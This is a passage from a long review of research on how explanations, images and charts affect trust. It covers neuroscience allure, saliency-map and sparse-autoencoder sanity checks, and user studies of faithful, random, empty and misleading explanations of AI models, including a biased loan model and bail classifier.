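In five new experiments, Michael and colleagues found the same thing for bad explanations, which let them compare the effect of the words with that of the picture.

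| | Brain image added to an article | Neuroscience text added to a bad explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New experiments | 10 | 5 |
| People in them | 1,971 | 797 |
| Pooled effect, including the original study | 0.07 on a 4-point scale | 0.40 on a 7-point scale |
| 95% interval | 0.00 to 0.14 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Cohen's d, approximate | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Neuroscience evidently still influenced the public, and Michael and colleagues suggest that the image added little because the BBC article was already full of it. An experiment by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, described in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015), supports this. People preferred explanations with irrelevant neuroscience to those without it, but adding a brain image to the neuroscience made no further difference.

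Length accounts for some of the appeal of such text. In an experiment with 322 people, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins found that longer explanations were also more satisfying. But Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) report in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* that several studies have found that length alone does not explain the effect of neuroscience.

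### How the text effect has held up

The broadest evidence comes from *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)* (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2023), which combined 60 experiments with 13,088 people. The average effect was 0.25 standard deviations, with a margin from 0.18 to 0.31. There were also signs of publication bias, meaning studies with disappointing results were probably less likely to appear, so the true average may be lower.

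The effect varied widely between experiments. Bennett and McLaughlin estimate that the true effect in a new study could be anywhere from −0.22 to 0.72. If the true effects follow a bell curve, neuroscience would have no effect or a negative one in about one in seven experiments.

Text had more effect than brain images. Neuroscience affected how satisfied people were, or how well they thought they understood, more than it affected jury verdicts or how convincing they found something. Effects were also larger when the same person saw material both with and without neuroscience. KNKX (2013) suggests that brain images, too, may still sway people when something draws attention to the images and readers have no better way to judge the research.

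Väth and colleagues ran a preregistered new version of Weisberg and colleagues' study and had 430 people rate up to four explanations each. As before, neuroscience raised ratings among people with less expertise, and the advantage shrank as expertise rose. But the researchers found no sign that neuroscience helped bad explanations more than good ones. If there was no such difference, the neuroscience didn't hide the flaws in the bad explanations, because readers gave both kinds extra credit and still preferred the good ones. However, the study may have had too few people to detect a difference. The researchers had hoped for 1,000, and detecting an interaction takes more people than detecting an average effect.

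The small preference for good explanations surprised Väth and colleagues. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, although the bad ones explained nothing. Some senior academics rated the bad explanations 2 or 3.

Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) found a related effect, in which people in several fields prefer explanations that refer to a more basic science, even when the reference is irrelevant. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure* records a student project that did not reproduce this (p = 0.38). The students also did not find that people preferred good explanations to bad ones (p = 0.06), a particularly strong result in the original study, so their experiment may not have been sensitive enough to settle the question.

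### Why small studies gave large effects

McCabe and Castel's BBC experiment had 54 people in each group, so an effect had to reach about d = 0.38 to count as significant. If the true effect of a brain image is d = 0.1, the experiment would find a significant result less than one time in ten, and the published effect would then be nearly four times too large. Detecting a true effect of 0.1 reliably takes more than 3,000 people.

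Tal and Wansink's second experiment had half as many people, so an effect would have had to be even larger, about 0.53. If many teams run small experiments and journals publish the significant ones, the first reports of a weak effect will usually exaggerate it, even if nobody was careless or dishonest.

### One article and one chart

Michael and colleagues' large sample of people doesn't make up for their use of a single article in all ten brain-image experiments. That article was the one without flawed reasoning, so their pooled estimate does not directly test whether a brain image makes the argument about television and arithmetic seem sound. They had good reasons for choosing the article, since it had produced McCabe and Castel's largest effect and allowed a simple comparison with no image. They also cite other work that questions the allure of brain images, including a 2012 study by Gruber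 and Dickerson.

Väth and colleagues' classroom data show that a single example can be misleading. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 students at Göttingen each used a scale from −2 to 2 to rate one explanation of the same finding, that people tend to overestimate what others know.

| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Bad explanation | −0.04 | 0.07 |

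For this finding, adding neuroscience made the good explanation less satisfying and barely affected ratings of the bad one. Anyone who had tested only this finding would have concluded that neuroscience doesn't make explanations more satisfying. In the online study, which used 18 findings, ratings varied about as much between findings as between good and bad explanations. The classroom pattern also became stable only after about 400 students, and it differed quite a lot between year groups.

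Dragicevic and Jansen's replications have the same limitation. They tested a two-bar chart about a drug for the common cold, so the results don't show that a chart of a complicated dataset would be equally unpersuasive. Dragicevic and Jansen also point out that a made-up drug is an artificial subject, and recommend testing charts of real facts about social issues.

### Adding a picture and improving one

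The failure of the two-bar chart is compatible with Lin and Thornton's finding that the more beautiful a graph is, the more people trust it. Tal and Wansink compared text with a chart to text alone, while Lin and Thornton compared better-looking graphs with worse-looking ones. Redesigning a graph can change how professional it seems even if including a graph adds no authority. An ugly graph might also count against a claim, and readers given only text don't see one.

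Adding a picture also makes several changes at once. Dragicevic and Jansen's bar chart replaced a sentence, introduced the word "Control" and showed the size of the difference at a glance. Each of these changes could affect belief, with some raising it and others lowering it.

Unlike these pictures, plots from an explanation tool are seldom redundant. A SHAP plot shows which features the tool credits, so any difference in trust between people who see it and people who don't may come from that information. A closer equivalent of the drug experiment would give all participants the features and their contributions in a sentence, and give half of the participants the bar plot as well. Participants would then say how much they trust the explanation and, as in Dragicevic and Jansen's study, be tested on whether they understood it. Using several models and datasets would guard against a result that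 depends on one example, and including some wrong explanations would show whether the plot makes errors harder to see.

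## Explanations that look right but do not reflect the model

Dragicevic and Jansen could mark their readers' answers because they knew the correct ones. Users of an explanation tool seldom have a correct answer to check an explanation against, so they tend to judge it by its plausibility, meaning how much sense it makes to them. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the model, and the reverse is also possible.

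| | Faithful to the model | Unfaithful to the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible to the reader** | A map highlights the bird in a photo, and the model did use the bird | A map highlights the bird, whatever the model used |
| **Implausible to the reader** | LIME highlights "Posting", which the newsgroup classifier really did rely on | A tool highlights words at random |

Explanations that look plausible but do not reflect the model are the hardest to catch. A reader can spot a misleading axis by reading its numbers, but a saliency map that highlights a bird looks the same whether or not the model used the bird to classify the image.

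### Randomising what the model has learned

A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a model's prediction. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that if a map explains what a neural network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Their main test had four steps:

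1. Take a network trained to recognise objects in photos, and draw a map for one photo, such as a picture of a junco (a small bird).
2. Replace the weights nearest the output with random numbers, and draw the map again.
3. Work back through the network in 17 stages until no learned weights remain, drawing a new map each time.
4. Compare each new map with the original, both by eye and with measures such as the correlation between their rankings of the pixels.

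| Method | How it works | Maps after randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Plots how fast the output changes with each pixel | Changed |
| GradCAM | Uses gradients at a late layer to mark broad regions | Changed |
| Guided BackProp | Computes gradients but discards negative values on the way back through the network | No visible change |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the GradCAM and Guided BackProp maps | No visible change |
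| Gradient times Input, Integrated Gradients | Weight the gradient by the pixel's own value | Bird still visible, but signs scrambled |

Guided BackProp produced much the same maps for a network that could recognise birds as for one that couldn't recognise anything. The maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard program that marks sharp changes in an image without using any model. Edges tend to outline the main object, which is the part of the image people expect a good model to rely on.

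A made-up image of four pixels shows why the bird survives in Gradient times Input.

| | Background 1 | Background 2 | Bird 1 | Bird 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Gradient, trained network | +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Map, trained network | 0 | 0 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Gradient, random network | −0.2 | +0.6 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Map, random network | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.4 |

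Both maps highlight the bird, because multiplying by zero blanks the background whatever the weights are. Only the signs differ, and plotting only the size of each value hides that difference. In the real test, the correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, while the unsigned maps stayed similar.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained new networks on data with shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than guessing on new images. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially. Gradient times Input and Integrated Gradients still showed the shape of a handwritten digit, and the researchers warn that an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate ones.

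### What passing and failing prove

If a method produces the same map with and without the learned weights, the map can't show what the network learned. It might still reflect the network's architecture, which affects how even an untrained network responds to an image.

Whether a method fails the test also depends on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. The plain gradient and Guided BackProp both highlighted the right object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. When a photo has one obvious subject, a random network's map may highlight it too, so the original test was less able to distinguish a trained network from a random one.

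Passing the randomisation test is weaker evidence than failing it. A method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would pass, because new weights would give new noise. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a new image classifier, finds that the maps change, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". This shows only that the maps depend on the weights. Showing that the regions matter would require altering them and seeing whether the prediction changes.

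*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that explanations from DeepLift SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, also changed when the model's weights were randomised. That rules out the worst failure for this version, explanations that don't depend on the weights at all, but it doesn't show that any particular SHAP plot is right.

### Features from language models that had learned nothing

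Researchers have since applied the same control to language models. These models turn each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers that people can't interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rebuild each list from a few items in a dictionary of tens of thousands. Researchers call these items features and hope each one matches a concept the model uses.

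There are too many features to label by hand, so another language model describes each feature from the passages that activate it most strongly. A description scores well if a language model can use it to predict where the feature will be active. The score measures how well the description fits the feature, but people can easily mistake a high score for evidence that the model being explained learned the feature.

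Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of public language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In many settings, features from the random models got about the same automated interpretability scores as features from the trained ones, especially in the larger models. When the researchers gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, the scores fell to roughly chance. So the score can detect a complete lack of structure, but a model's features can score well even if the model has learned nothing.

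Some descriptions sound much more sophisticated than the features they describe. One feature from a random model was active on the token "Christian", including in the name Hans Christian Andersen. Its description mentioned nouns with meanings "often related to religion or technology". Another was active on "Stark", as in Starkville and Tony Stark, and its description referred to people or entities with authority over something.

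These features may still be faithful to the random model. A random network usually gives the same token a similar list of numbers each time, and an SAE can correctly detect that similarity. But it would be a mistake to conclude from the high score that the model had learned a concept of authority.

Heap and colleagues found a measure that separated the two kinds of model better. For each feature, they calculated the entropy of its activity across tokens:

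$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here *p* is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token *t*. With logarithms to base 2, *H* is 0 if the feature responds to one token and 3 if it responds equally to eight. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few. Some features in trained models responded to a wide range of tokens and also had an accurate description, as one would expect of a feature that represents a real concept.

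Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs may capture something real in trained models. A forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, reports other interpretability researchers' view that the results are valid but partly due to the scoring software used. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work in which SAEs did considerably better on trained chess models than on random ones, so comparisons with random models do not always give the same result.

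### Randomising the tool instead of the model

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE and left the language model unchanged. One version started with random feature directions and could adjust each only within a limit. Its descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE, and it did about as well at editing facts inside the model.

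The limit still allowed this version to learn quite a lot. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A direction that combines 0.8 of its starting point with 0.6 of a feature the model uses stays within that limit and has a similarity of about 0.6 with that feature.

Versions with completely frozen parts did worse. With one SAE design, freezing the directions cut the share of the model's activity it could reproduce from 85% to 58%. With another, scores for editing facts fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. Training evidently matters, but less than a researcher would assume from the trained SAE's high scores alone.

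Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, so they could check how many each SAE recovered. In the more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four SAE designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. The researchers describe their findings as a critique of how people evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of SAEs.

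Later work in 2026 used similar controls, with mixed results:

- *SAE-Audit* (2026) compared SAE features with clinical concepts annotated by experts. The trained SAE detected 58 of them, compared with 19 for an untrained random dictionary of the same size. Training clearly helped, but without the control it would have got the credit for all 58.
- *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an SAE to detect a lasting trace of further training in a language model. A random dictionary detected the trace too, so the researchers decided not to call it an "SAE signature". They tried only one random dictionary.
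- *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high description scores in a random model, GPT-2. But repeated SAE training runs did not find the same features there, so the researchers suggest checking whether features recur as well as whether they have good descriptions.

### When the highlighted words are random

None of these tests involved users. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied a model's accuracy and the faithfulness of its explanations separately. Participants had to identify offensive tweets for a company. They classified 15 tweets alone, then saw the same tweets again with a classifier's predictions, which were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time.

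Some participants saw the four words in each tweet that most influenced the classifier, some saw four words highlighted at random, and some saw no highlights. To check the highlights, the researchers ran the classifier on only the four highlighted words. Its verdict matched the one for the full tweet at least 97% of the time with the most influential words, compared with 72% to 77% with random words.

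The study had 286 participants across the nine conditions, after excluding people who failed an attention check or did not finish. It measured trust with a 19-item questionnaire and by how often participants abandoned a correct answer for the classifier's wrong one, as a share of the opportunities to do so.

| Classifier accuracy | Highlights | Self-reported trust | Followed the classifier into an error |
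|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 3% | Faithful | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 7% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |

Accuracy had the largest effect on self-reported trust. The faithfulness of the highlights affected trust only for the middling classifier, where random highlights lowered it by a Cohen's d of about 0.8. People who saw the best classifier without highlights reported the most trust in it but were the least likely to agree with it when it was wrong.

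Faithful highlights made people more likely to follow the best classifier's mistakes than no highlights did. A faithful highlight may point to an offensive-looking word that misled the classifier, and that word can mislead the reader too. But the figures come from very few decisions. The best classifier made about one mistake in 15 tweets, and each group had about 32 people, so 36% is roughly 12 people and 6% is two. The gap between faithful and random highlights could be due to chance.

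Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that faithful explanations can't mislead users into trusting a bad classifier. But their bad classifier was wrong about almost every tweet, and participants could read the tweets themselves, which made it much easier to judge than a loan model.

The random highlights were implausible as well as unfaithful, so people who lost trust in the tool may have been reacting only to how nonsensical the highlights looked. Papenmeier and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test explanations that look meaningful but misrepresent the model.

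Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* that people judge a model by whether its explanations make sense to them. Participants significantly underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations were less meaningful to humans, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. People may therefore place too little trust in a model that works well for reasons they find strange.

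In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues tested plausible explanations with low faithfulness, which they call "bogus explanations". Participants judged whether a Eurovision song was a winner or a loser. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none, and most tended towards their own intuitive choice. Plausible explanations therefore don't always persuade, at least when people have opinions of their own. Few people can form an opinion about a model's inner workings, though most can about a pop song.

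### Guessing a classifier's mistakes

If visual explanations help people understand a model, they should also help people predict its errors. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) showed 150 crowd workers photos that a classifier had mislabelled. The workers saw the correct label and had to pick the classifier's incorrect label from five options. Some also saw five saliency maps, made with three methods.

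In the first experiment, 81% of guesses were right without the maps and 73% with them. But the two conditions used different photos, and most workers took part in both. The second experiment used the same 200 photos in both conditions, with different workers in each, and accuracy was 73% without the maps and 63% with them.

| Probable reason for the classifier's error | Photos | Correct without maps | Correct with maps |
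|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at only part of the object | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| Chose another object in the photo | 20 | 71% | 74% |
| Confused similar-looking things | 112 | 84% | 66% |
| Relied on the background | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| The "correct" label was itself wrong | 6 | 77% | 67% |

Nearly all of the net loss came from cases where the classifier confused similar-looking things. The four other options came at random from a list of 1,000 labels, so in these cases a worker could often ignore the model and pick the option that looked most like the photo. The maps may have distracted workers from a strategy that already worked. The maps slightly improved guesses when the classifier had responded to part of an object or to the wrong object. Knowing the location should help in those cases, but the gains could be due to chance.

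The maps could have done harm even if they were faithful to the model. Two of the three methods were GradCAM and SmoothGrad, whose maps had changed in Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests. A map can correctly show which part of an image influenced a classifier without showing how the classifier interpreted that part. Shen and Huang did not measure faithfulness, and they showed all the maps together, so their study can't show whether one good map would have helped.

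### Explanations with almost no content

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues based their experiment in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019) on a 1970s study in which Ellen Langer and colleagues asked to jump the queue at a photocopier. For small requests, 60% of people agreed when the researcher gave no reason, 94% when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% when the researcher gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

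Eiband and colleagues asked 30 people to use a mock-up diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother. One group got no explanations. Another got real ones, which described how the app used her details and how certain its output was. The third got empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
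| Participants | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Chose the recommended salad, which the mother disliked | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Eight of the ten people who received empty explanations also agreed that these had made the algorithm more understandable, even though the explanations contained almost no information about how it worked.

The salad choices are harder to interpret. The "empty" explanation told people that they would "reach the best result with the recommendation". The reason it gave was circular, but this was still a claim about the salad, and some participants mentioned it when explaining their choice. Each group also had only ten people, so the difference between zero and four could be due to chance (p is about 0.09), and the effects of empty and real explanations could differ greatly despite their identical results. Eiband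 and colleagues recommend that future studies compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with none.

### Explanations written by a different model

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) ran a more recent test with language models in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high school graduates difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

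There were five groups of 25. One saw only the answers, and the others also saw one of these explanations:

- R1's reasoning trace, the text it had generated before answering
- a summary of that trace
- an argument for the answer
- arguments both for and against it.

A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments after seeing R1's answer, so they could not be a record of how R1 reached it.

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Rated the explanation helpful |
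|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 57% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 64% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 83% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 72% |

For helpfulness, participants rated whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They gave the highest ratings to one-sided arguments written by another model, and the lowest to the reasoning traces R1 produced on the way to its answers. This shows that text unconnected to how an AI reached its answer can make people feel they understand the process. It doesn't show that people preferred a false account to a true one because, as Palod and colleagues point out, the traces may not be faithful either.

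The evidence on wrong answers does not clearly support the claim in the paper's abstract that traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. People accepted wrong answers equally often with and without a trace, and the four-point rise with one-sided arguments is well within the margin of error of about 14 points. The seven-point fall with arguments on both sides is promising but could also be chance.

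Palod and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, in which people who saw each answer on its own trusted those with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones. Most users of an explanation tool likewise see one plot of one model and have nothing to compare it with.

A data scientist could make the missing comparison by shuffling the outcome column, retraining the model, repeating this several times, and asking a colleague to pick out the real model's plot from the shuffled ones. With one real plot and 19 others, a guess would succeed 5% of the time. If the colleague could do no better than that, they would have no reason to treat a plot's plausibility as evidence that the model had learned something real. Picking the right plot would not prove that the plot was faithful to the model, for the same reason that passing Adebayo and colleagues' test does not.

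## Six explanation displays of the same biased model (2025)

The way a tool presents a faithful explanation can make a model's fault easier or harder to notice. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed people six explanation displays of the same loan model, which favoured men. People who understood the model better tended to trust it less, and the researchers argue that noticing its bias lowered their trust. Participants rated their trust in the model, not in the plots or the tools, so lower trust could mean that a display had worked well.

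The 818 participants came from Prolific, and about three-quarters knew nothing about machine learning or were beginners. Kaufman and colleagues trained the model on the census income data that the 2020 study also used, treating a high income as grounds for a loan. The model used only age, education, occupation, weekly hours and sex. In the data, 31% of men and 11% of women met the standard for a loan, a ratio of about three to one. In a test set, the model approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women, a ratio of about seventeen to one.

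Each participant saw one kind of display in seven scenarios. Three scenarios showed a man, three showed a woman, and one compared a man and a woman who differed only in sex, only one of whom got a loan.

### The same numbers in different designs

Kaufman and colleagues classified 26 displays by 27 yes-or-no design features, such as whether colour shows the direction of an input's effect. They then picked six displays, from five public tools, that covered most of these features. About 73 people saw each display.

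| Display | What it shows | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | A bar for each feature, with the predicted probability and a coloured table | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | Arrows that step from a base value to the prediction | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | The same contributions packed into one bar | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | A coloured table of contributions | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
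| Ceteris-Paribus (CP) | A chart for each feature, showing how the prediction would change if only that feature changed | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | A rule listing conditions that almost guarantee the same prediction | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The researchers gave all the displays the same feature ranking and contribution values, using SHAP's ranking as the default. The "LIME" display therefore had LIME's design but not necessarily the numbers LIME would have calculated. As a result, the study mostly compares designs and can't show which tool is more faithful.

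The displays still differed in content. LIME, SHAP and ELI5 divide a prediction into contributions from each feature, a CP plot shows how sensitive the prediction is to each feature, and Anchors gives a rule. When people trusted the model more after seeing CP plots than SHAP plots, the cause could have been the plots' design or the kind of information they showed.

The two SHAP plots avoid this problem because they show the same values. People who saw the force plot trusted the model about six points less than people who saw the waterfall plot. The published regression results imply that trust scores had a standard deviation of roughly 22 points, which makes the difference a Cohen's d of about 0.3. With groups this small, it could be due to chance. The difference between the CP and force plots is 12.5 points, or a d of about 0.6. Of the 15 pairwise differences in trust, it is the only one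 that would clearly remain statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

The totals don't show whether people trusted the model a lot or a little. If participants had rated all five trust questions from 1 to 6 in all seven scenarios, totals would range from 35 to 210. An average total of about 50 would then mean an average rating of about 1.4, close to the lowest possible, so the totals were probably scored some other way.

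### Did better understanding lower trust?

Across the 438 people who saw these displays, comprehension and trust had a correlation of −0.28. Kaufman and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of this relationship ran through perceived bias. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust:

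$$0.27 \times (-2.35) \approx -0.63$$

Someone who scored ten points higher on comprehension would trust the model about six points less because they saw more bias in it. Among people who saw equal amounts of bias, comprehension had no detectable relationship with trust (+0.05 per point).

The averages in the table fit this account well. The six displays fall in the same order from most to least perceived bias as from least to most trust. Comprehension matches that order less closely, since people understood the LIME display best but trusted the model least with the force plot.

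However, a mediation analysis can't establish which opinion came first. People who disliked the model for some other reason may have looked harder for bias. The two measures also overlap, since people rated whether the model was fair for one and whether it was accurate for the other. The published figures imply a correlation of about −0.8 between perceived bias and trust, high enough to suggest that both measures partly reflected people's general opinion of the model.

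Some answers that counted as perceiving bias may have had nothing to do with discrimination. Participants' bias scores rose if they disagreed that the model used all the features it should. Someone could disagree because the loan model had no information about debts or past repayments, without having noticed how it treats women.

### Questions that suited some displays better

The comprehension questions asked whether the model would approve the loan, which feature mattered most, and which features pushed the model towards yes or no. The LIME group earned about two-thirds of its score on the last question. LIME, SHAP and ELI5 displays show the answer to that question directly, using colour, position or a plus or minus sign. Readers of a CP plot have to work it out, and an Anchors rule leaves out features it doesn't need.

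A correct reading of a CP plot may conflict with SHAP's values. Suppose a model gives a typical applicant a score of 0.30. Changing only the occupation to that of a particular applicant raises the score to 0.60, changing only the weekly hours raises it to 0.70, and changing both raises it to 0.60. For someone with those hours, this occupation lowers the score from 0.70 to 0.60, so a reader of the CP plot could reasonably say that the occupation pushes towards refusal. SHAP averages this fall of 0.10 with the rise of 0.30 from changing the occupation alone, and gives occupation a contribution of +0.10. If the answer key followed SHAP, the reader's answer would count as wrong.

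Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that CP plots are not designed to show feature importance. The choice of questions therefore partly explains the 15-point comprehension gap between two of the displays, CP and Anchors, and the other four. People who saw CP plots may have understood things about the model that the questions didn't cover.

Trust can also rise with understanding. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, adding a language model's text to seven explanation plots raised 128 people's understanding by 0.35 points and their trust in the model's prediction by 0.26 points, both on five-point scales. A mediation analysis attributed 0.24 points of the gain in trust to better understanding.

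That experiment was not designed around a biased model, so readers had less reason to lose trust as they learned more. Its participants also rated their own understanding instead of answering test questions. In Kaufman and colleagues' study, self-rated and tested comprehension correlated at only 0.33. Some of the added text also promoted the system. For a model that inspects circuit boards, the text included a statement that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%.

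### Three experiments on the cause

Kaufman and colleagues ran three more experiments to test whether the relationships were causal. The table gives the effect of each change as Cohen's d.

| Change | What stayed the same | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added explicit values to CP plots | The biased model | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replaced the biased model with a fairer one | The display design | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
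| Used a more complex display instead of a simpler one | The biased model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The first experiment isolated the effect of stating feature contributions outright. One group saw ordinary CP plots, while the other could hover over a plot to see the size and direction of a feature's contribution, such as +0.07 for an age of 55. Showing the values greatly improved comprehension, partly because it supplied answers to the test questions.

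The effect on trust is less certain because the researchers reused their earlier CP survey results as the comparison group. That group had the highest average trust of the six, and the highest of several averages is usually high partly by luck. A new group shown the same plots would probably have trusted the model somewhat less, perhaps by a d of 0.1.

The second experiment tested whether people respond to a real difference in fairness. Both groups saw a new display that combined parts of the LIME and SHAP force designs. One group saw the biased model, and the other saw a model constrained to approve men and women, and older and younger people, at nearly equal rates. People trusted the fairer model more, even though its accuracy was slightly lower (79.0% compared with 81.4%), a difference they had little chance of noticing from seven scenarios.

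Self-interest may explain some of this increase. In the six original surveys, participants trusted the model much more when they expected it to give them a loan or thought it would be right to refuse them one (d = 1.26). The fairer model made different recommendations, so more participants may have expected it to approve them. Some participants still considered the fairer model discriminatory because its inputs included sex and age, and gave less weight to how it used them.

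The third experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of display design, because the model was equally biased in both conditions. One version of the combined display added CP plots when participants hovered over a feature, while the other had no CP plots or axes. People who saw the more complex version perceived less bias and trusted the model more, but their comprehension hardly changed.

The more complex version contained more information, although the researchers describe it as a design that obscures bias. A CP plot for sex shows what the model would predict for the same applicant if only their sex were different, which is about as direct a demonstration of discrimination as a plot can give. If the design hid the bias, it did so by making the display harder to take in. The two versions differed in both the CP plots and the axes, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.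 A more elaborate display might also raise trust directly, in which case the result would not prove that perceived bias was the cause.

### How strong the trust effects are

Kaufman and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for all three effects on trust, which seem too small for groups of about 75 people. With one score per person, the p-values would be about 0.1 for the explicit values, 0.01 for the fairer model and 0.2 for the more complex display. The analysis could have produced much smaller p-values by treating each person's answers to the seven scenarios as independent. That would exaggerate the evidence, because someone who distrusts the model in one scenario will probably distrust it in the next.

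There is therefore good evidence that explicit values improve comprehension and that the fairer model increases trust. The evidence that a redesign alone can raise trust in a biased model is suggestive, but it needs a larger replication. The estimated effect is also modest (d = 0.20). A randomly chosen person who saw the more complex display would be more trusting than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 56% of the time.

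All the surveys used the same loan task and measured trust by ratings, without requiring anyone to act on the model's advice. Sex discrimination is a familiar problem, so seeing sex among the inputs may have prompted people to look for it. They might have more trouble noticing that a model had learned a false spike at age 38, which most data scientists missed in the 2020 sessions.

### Leaving the fault out of the explanation

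Removing evidence of bias from an explanation can affect trust much more than redesigning the explanation. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a classifier that used race and gender to judge whether defendants were too risky to release on bail. They asked 41 law students whether they would trust it enough to deploy it. Each student saw either the classifier's own rules or one of three simplified explanations.

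| What students saw | Would trust the classifier |
|---|---|
| The classifier's own rules | 9.1% |
| An explanation that mentioned race, gender, past jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
| An explanation that mentioned none of these | 70% |
| An explanation that mentioned only past jail terms and missed court dates | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, but the gap between 9% and 88% is far too large to be due to chance. The last explanation was the most misleading, since the classifier did not use past jail terms or missed court dates. In an earlier survey, these were the features law students most wanted such a classifier to use.

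The misleading explanation still matched 98.2% of the classifier's decisions. This is possible when features are correlated. In the extreme case, if two features always have the same value, a rule based on one makes the same predictions as a rule based on the other. Lakkaraju and Bastani call this match "fidelity", but an explanation can match every decision and still be unfaithful in the sense used here if it misdescribes how the classifier reached them.

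All the displays in Kaufman and colleagues' study came from a model that used sex as an input, and the design of each display affected how easily people noticed the role of sex. The misleading bail explanation gave law students no way to discover the role of race and gender. When Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students explore different explanations of the same classifier, only one trusted the classifier. Six people are too few to show that exploration solves the problem, but a student who asked how the classifier treats people of different races would at least learn what the misleading explanation left out.

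*Explaining Models* (2019) compared local explanations, which cover a single decision, with global ones, which describe the whole model. Local explanations produced a larger difference in fairness ratings between cases the model treated unfairly and other cases. Kaufman and colleagues tested only local displays, so their results may not apply to SHAP's overall ranking of features.

### Tool names and attractive plots

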